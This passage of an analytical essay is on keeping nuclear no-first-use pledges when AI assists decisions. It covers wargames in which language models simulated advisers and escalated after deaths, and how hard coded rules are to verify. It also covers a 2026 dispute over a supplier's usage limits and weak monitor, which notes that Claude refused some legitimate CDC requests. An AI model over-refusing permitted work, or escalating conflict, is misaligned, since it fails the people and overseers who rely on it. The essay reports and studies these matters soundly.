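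Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, which is based on an interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of the participants launched, even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false. Kütt told Borger that very few chose not to respond at all. Weiner and Kütt have since deposited transcripts of the sessions and of interviews with the participants (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025), so other researchers can look for the participants' reasons.

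These players were trying to retaliate, so the experiment is evidence about accidental breaches of a no-first-use pledge, not deliberate ones. If the alarm had been false, two-thirds of these presidents would have started a nuclear war. Borger rejected all three options and ordered a strike only after the first missiles had landed and someone had confirmed that the attack was real. That order would satisfy even the strictest reading of China's pledge, but he had to come up with it himself because it was not among the options on the paper.

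A real president would know more about the state of the world than a student in a headset, but would perhaps have had no more practice. The researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill. Others had sometimes discussed options with aides around a table, or had sent someone else in their place.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

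According to Emery's history, when the American military replaced human players with computer models in some wargames, play became more "rational", but the computers also used nuclear weapons more. The best modern comparison of people and machines is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which gave the same crisis to national-security experts and to language models.

The 214 experts played in 48 teams, as advisers to an American president in a scenario set in 2026. In the first half, Chinese militia boats surround a US aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and the teams recommend rules for opening fire, including rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second half, the teams plan what to do after the president has used the weapon and it has misfired, killing Chinese crew members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 games, playing whole teams of people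 with backgrounds similar to those of the experts.

The models chose many of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did: 16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first half, all three models were more restrained than the experts in one respect, because they more often recommended "Hold fire unless fired upon", which is a no-first-use rule for conventional weapons.

The models' restraint depended on their instructions. The president had set three priorities, in order: protect American lives, protect the ships, and avoid escalation. When the researchers removed these from the briefing, GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often recommended holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire at the Chinese boats when the priorities were included. The models may still have been following the instructions, since avoiding escalation came last, but including it below two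 other aims did not make them more restrained. The experts always had the priorities, so nobody knows how much the priorities affected their choices.

Lamparth and colleagues also calculated how often a team that had been aggressive or restrained in the first half was aggressive in the second.

| Players | Aggressive after an aggressive start | Aggressive after a restrained start |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
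| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

About a third of the restrained expert teams stayed restrained after the misfire, compared with a quarter or fewer of the restrained teams that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o simulated. The margin of error for the experts is about 14 percentage points either way, so the difference is only suggestive. In every group, most restrained teams became aggressive once people had died.

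When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to state a team's decision directly, they were less aggressive than the experts. They approached the experts' level when they first wrote out a discussion between the players, and GPT-4o exceeded it. The discussions were poor, and the simulated players hardly ever disagreed. *AI Arms and Influence* oversimplifies these results when it summarises the study as finding the models significantly more aggressive than the experts.

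Describing every team member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath also made no significant difference to how the models played, whereas a person's disposition made a very large difference in Slovic's surveys. The models therefore failed to simulate people, although a government might welcome an adviser whose advice did not change with the temperament of the people around it. War on the Rocks argues more generally that wargames played by language models provide data about language models rather than people.

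This study cannot settle whether people or machines would keep a nuclear pledge more faithfully. All three models are obsolete, and they were imitating people, not giving their own advice. The game also had no nuclear options, as Jensen and colleagues point out. The study's design would suit this question well if someone repeated it with current models, a written pledge and a nuclear strike among the options.

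### People who take advice from software

The person who decides will probably have software to help, so how well the two together keep to stated policy matters more than how well either does alone. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking it. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

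Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in 1999 with students who monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, but the students knew that the instruments were always right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, about 65% followed the recommendation anyway.

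Students in a laboratory have less training and less at stake than missile officers. The Patriot crews of 2003 were trained, but their training had taught them to trust the system. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew a lot were more balanced. A head of government who has had a few briefings on AI might well rely on it too much.

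In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, some teams of experts learned that the AI-enabled weapon was very accurate and others that it was less so, but this had no significant effect on the rules they recommended for it. With only about 24 teams in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, experts who set rules for a weapon should ideally respond clearly to how often it makes mistakes.

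None of these experiments involved nuclear command. In *Play to Prevent*, Rautenbach proposes wargames to study how people and AI systems would work together there, because players would have to make a series of decisions with partial information.

The cockpit figures can at least illustrate what such a wargame should measure. Suppose an officer checks a list of options for breaches of a no-first-use pledge. Without software, the officer misses 3% of the breaches, the same rate as the students. Suppose also that with software that labels some breaches, the officer notices every labelled breach but misses 41% of the unlabelled ones.

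| Breaches the software fails to label | Breaches that officer and software both miss |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% |
| 7% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

Software that fails to label 2% of breaches makes the officer more reliable, but at 20% the officer would do better without it. The break-even point is a little over 7%. A program could easily stay below that rate in calm tests and exceed it in a losing war, when the options are unusual and staff phrase their questions to get a particular answer.

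The officer could instead check the list before seeing the labels. The officer would miss 3% of breaches and the worst software in the table would miss 20%, so if their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 0.6%. The real figure would be higher, because both would probably find the same cases difficult, such as a warning strike over empty ocean. Checking first also takes longer, which is easy to allow for when staff prepare the options in advance but much harder once the president is waiting for them.

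## Who can change the rule, and can an adversary check it?

A no-first-use rule in software restrains a government only until someone replaces the rule, however well it works in tests. Software is easy to replace, and a rival may have no way to detect the change. The United States and Russia faced both problems in 1994, when they implemented a public promise about their missiles as a setting in the missiles' computers.

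### The 1994 promise to stop aiming missiles

On January 14, 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would order the "detargeting" of their strategic nuclear missiles by May 30. They declared that the two countries would no longer operate nuclear forces "day-to-day, in a manner that presumes they are adversaries" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, govinfo). Britain and Russia made a similar agreement that February.

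The change to American missiles depended on their type. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper missiles afterwards contained no targeting information. The older Minuteman III's computer needed a constant alignment reference, so the Air Force set the missile to a target in the open ocean.

The promise took very little work to undo, because the missiles kept their warheads and crews could restore the targets in "seconds to minutes". Feiveson (2000), in *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse*, called the pact symbolic because the missiles still had their wartime targets in computer memory. That conflicts with FAS's account of three of the four American missile types, unless Feiveson meant Russian missiles or the launch equipment that feeds targets to American ones.

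Supporters argued that detargeting would at least help in an accident, because a missile launched by mistake would not hit a strategic target. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* reports that Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, disagreed and said that Russian missiles launched by accident would automatically revert to their previous targets. If he was right, detargeting Russian missiles would not have helped in an accident. An engineer who encodes a no-first-use pledge would likewise need to check what the machine does when it restarts, loses its settings or receives an order that nobody planned for.

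Neither side could verify the other's compliance. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* noted that outside observers had not been allowed to confirm the new targeting, and the newspaper's *Nukes Without Targets* reported that some critics called the agreement "totally unverifiable". A target is a small amount of data in a computer, so a missile aimed at the ocean looks exactly like one aimed at Moscow. To check the target, an inspector would have to read the computer's memory, which might reveal how the guidance system works. Even then, the inspector would learn only the current setting, which a crew could change before the inspector left the site.

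Governments kept making the same promise anyway. In May 1997 Yeltsin unexpectedly announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries, and his aides quickly explained that he had meant only that Russia would stop targeting those countries. Removing the warheads would have been a much bigger concession, because it takes far longer to undo and satellites have some chance of seeing it. In June 1998 the United States and China agreed not to target each other. At a July briefing quoted in FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*, the Pentagon admitted that nobody had worked out any details and added that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994. The new pledge therefore changed nothing on the American side.

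The 1994 agreement had some political value as a sign that relations had improved. But this fits Talmadge, Michelini and Narang's finding that rivals believe pledges when relations are already fairly good, so it gives little reason to expect that a software setting would reassure anyone in a crisis.

### What a rival can observe

Some kinds of restraint are much easier to observe than a missile's target. The table compares several. Apart from the figure for targets, the times are rough estimates that would vary by country.

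| Restraint | What a rival might see if it ended | Time needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads stored apart from missiles | Guarded convoys leaving storage sites | Hours to days |
| Submarines kept in port | Empty berths | Hours to days |
| Mobile launchers kept in their garrisons | Launchers on the road | Minutes to hours |
| Missiles without targets | Nothing | Seconds to minutes |
| A no-first-use rule in launch software | Nothing | As long as it takes to load another program or enter an override |
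| A no-first-use instruction to a planning model | Nothing | As long as it takes to edit a sentence |

Suppose a country needs 12 hours to mount its warheads, and a rival's satellites pass over the storage sites every three hours. If the rival recognises the activity on the first pass after work begins, it has at least nine hours' notice. But if the only restraint is a setting that takes ten seconds to change, even a rival allowed to check it every day would probably get no notice.

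Even visible restraints can be hard to verify. A closed silo hides whether the missile inside has a warhead, so China's move from stored warheads to loaded silos would make its restraint harder to observe. A submarine on patrol carries its missiles ready to fire, and a rival can't learn the crew's orders by counting empty berths. A higher alert level is also ambiguous, because a country will send its launchers out of their garrisons to protect them whether it fears an attack or plans one.

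Arms control treaties have dealt with what inspectors can see. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, each country could make up to 18 inspections a year and count the warheads on a missile it chose. Inspectors had no right to examine the missile's software. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and that the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

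### Proving which program is running

A rival could verify a coded rule most simply by reading the code, but Schwartz and Horowitz think states are highly unlikely to share the source code of an automated launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. States would have the same fear about a no-first-use lock, because an enemy who read its code could learn which sensors to destroy to keep it shut.

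Even if a rival could read the source code, it could not be sure that the machine followed the rule. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how someone could alter a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, so that it added a secret way into the program. An inspector could read every line of the source and find nothing wrong. A rival therefore needs evidence about the program that is running, and computer scientists have several methods that could supply some of it without revealing the code. No state is publicly known to have applied them to nuclear command.

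The most basic tool for checking software is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string. A state could publish the hash of its launch software and later let an inspector calculate it again. A match would prove that the file was the same one, but not what the program did or whether the missiles were using it.

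In remote attestation, a special chip calculates the hash when the computer starts and signs it with a secret key, so that a rival elsewhere can check which program loaded. The rival has to trust whoever made the chip. Few rivals would trust one made in the country they are checking, and that country is unlikely to put a foreign chip in its nuclear command system. In 2018 researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors, which would have let an attacker forge the signatures. A system that accepts outside queries also gives hackers a possible way in.

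The most ambitious method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. You then say whether they were swapped. If you were guessing, the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

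*Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2017) proposed that public bodies could combine hashes with such proofs to show that they had applied one fixed rule to everybody, even if the rule was secret. In principle, a state could similarly prove that the program with a published hash cannot lead to a launch unless an attack has been recorded. This is plausible for a short coded rule but would not work for a language model that writes briefings, because nobody can express "never argues for a first strike" as a mathematical statement to be proved. For such a model, a state could show at most that a particular model had given a particular answer.

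Nuclear inspections have inspired similar ideas for hardware. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method for confirming that a warhead matches a reference warhead without learning its design. Governments might eventually accept something like this for a lock. But inspectors can seal and count warheads, whereas a program can be copied any number of times.

All these methods prove something about one machine, but they don't prove that the missile can be launched only through that machine. To rule out a bypass, inspectors would have to trace every route from the leader to the weapon, which is what states most want to hide. Spot checks would help only partly. If 20 of a state's 400 launchers had a secret bypass, inspectors who thoroughly examined ten at random would have a 40% chance of finding at least one. They would need to examine 60 to raise the chance to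 96%, and the state could install more bypasses after they left.

### China's proposals for a mutual treaty

China proposed a no-first-use treaty in its 1994 draft and again in July 2024. Unlike a unilateral pledge, a mutual one gives each government something in return that it would lose by cheating. But a treaty that only repeated the pledge would not solve the verification problem.

China and Russia have had a mutual no-first-use pledge since 1994, when they also promised not to target each other. They reaffirmed both commitments in a 2001 friendship treaty. Neither has published a procedure for checking the other's compliance. Their agreement shows that two nuclear powers can make a mutual pledge while relations are improving, but no serious crisis between them has tested it.

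An unverifiable treaty might still do some good. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend a multilateral ban on automated nuclear launch, although they think compliance would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to verify. A formal commitment would make cheating more damaging, and governments could strengthen it by writing it into domestic law. The same reasoning applies to no first use, but a government that believed it was losing a war for its survival might not care much about the damage to its reputation.

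A stronger treaty would tie the pledge to something visible, for example by requiring each country to store most of its warheads away from its missiles. China's traditional posture came close. The United States and Russia would have to change much more, because they keep loaded missiles in silos and on submarines. Stored warheads are also a tempting target. In a crisis, each side might see the other mounting warheads and hurry to do the same, so the treaty would need to leave both with enough protected weapons that neither has to rush.

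Perry World House doubts that superpower arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers and sees more promise in agreements about AI. One reason it gives is that AI began as a commercial technology, so its standards and testing practices are already partly public. For example, governments could agree on a set of crisis cases, run their planning models on them, and exchange the results. A state could submit a model that follows the pledge more closely than the one it actually uses, but the exchange would at least show where governments disagreed about what the pledge required.

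### Who holds the override

A government would almost certainly want an override for its own lock, in case an attack destroyed the detonation sensors. But whoever holds the override could also use it to launch a first strike, so the lock would be only as reliable as that person.

One remedy is to divide the override among several people. Suppose five officials each hold a key, and each has a 90% chance of surviving an attack and being reachable. If the override needs all five keys, it will work only 59% of the time. If it needs any three, it will work 99% of the time. One attack could kill several officials in the same city, so the 99% figure would be lower in practice, but a government might still settle for three keys because requiring all five is so much less reliable. The three officials must not all owe their jobs to the leader whose order they are supposed to check.

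In the United States, a coded rule that rested on an executive order would last only until a president cancelled the order.

The armed forces also have control, though less visibly, because they install and maintain the equipment. Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code for those missiles to eight zeros so that a lock Washington had ordered would not delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that crews had never used such a code. If Blair was right, officers had made the lock useless while the political leaders who ordered it believed it was working.

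In the United States, legislation would be harder to change quietly because repeal would require public votes. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in 2016 would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised one. Congress has not passed it, and critics argue that it would interfere with the president's powers as commander-in-chief. A rival could read such a law but still couldn't see whether the software followed it. Legislation would offer a rival less assurance against quiet changes in China, where the legislature does not act independently of the Communist Party.

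### When a company sets the limits

Private companies train most of the language models that armed forces use, so a supplier also has some influence over the rules. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over how much influence a supplier should have. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out much of the record.

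American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. It refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth had the company designated a "supply chain risk".

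An early report, Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), said the two limits were in both the contract and safeguards built into the models. The court record, which is more precise, describes the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. The company could not see the department's prompts. A monitor on the government version of Claude recorded risk scores but could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

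The same record contains an example of a limit in the model itself. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The refusals did not require anyone to find a breach of contract, and the agency could not remove them by renegotiating a clause. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work.

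OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) includes part of the contract, which allows use "for all lawful purposes" but forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes its own policy, so it could weaken this protection by changing that policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published clause gives a date for the main directive on autonomous weapons, but not for "Department policy" in general.

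OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model than on wording. It runs the system in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over the surrounding safety software, and involves its own security-cleared staff. It says it can check independently whether anyone crosses its red lines.

| Where the limit is | Example | Who can change it | What happens if a user crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons | Both parties together | The supplier can end the contract if it finds out |
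| Usage policy | Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare | The supplier, within what the customer has accepted | The supplier can object if it finds out |
| Software around the model | OpenAI's classifiers | OpenAI | The software may block the request |
| The model's training | Claude's refusals in 2025 | The supplier, by training a new version | The model may refuse |

OpenAI's terms therefore give it more technical control over the running system than Anthropic had. The department apparently objected more to a supplier that would not accept "all lawful uses" in writing than to one with technical safeguards.

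### The argument over who should decide

The government's main argument is about accountability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". MeriTalk reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems and keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

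The department also feared losing a tool during a war. Emil Michael, an under secretary, said Anthropic had proposed in a meeting that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He warned that the company might alter or disable the model during operations. Anthropic replied that it had no access to a deployed model, and the California court found no evidence to the contrary.

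Anthropic agrees that military decisions belong to the government. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive argued that current systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he described the exceptions for autonomous weapons and surveillance as limits on broad areas of use, not a role in particular operations. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted by DW, said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On that account, the two sides disagreed more about who could rule out these uses than about the uses themselves.

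The courts have split. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation went beyond what a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries allows. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic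 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Both courts were partly right about who controls the model. A supplier cannot change a finished copy after handing it over, but a customer that wants better models has to keep accepting new versions, and each could behave differently. A no-first-use pledge trained into a model would therefore be secure only until the customer accepts the next version.

Neither company's published limits mention no first use. A planning officer could ask either model to compare options for a nuclear first strike without clearly breaching those limits, as long as people made the decision. If a supplier trained its model to refuse such requests from the United States, it would be imposing a doctrine that elected governments have considered and rejected, which is where the accountability argument is strongest. The supplier's best argument is about reliability, because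 it has tested the model most and may know of failures the customer has not seen. A sensible division would leave the doctrine to the government, require the supplier to disclose what the model does badly, and put the rule in separate code that the supplier cannot alter.

A rival would get little reassurance from a supplier's limits. The lawsuits made public an unusual amount about who could change an American military model and how, but they also showed how quickly a government can remove a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The department's order of March 2026 gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.
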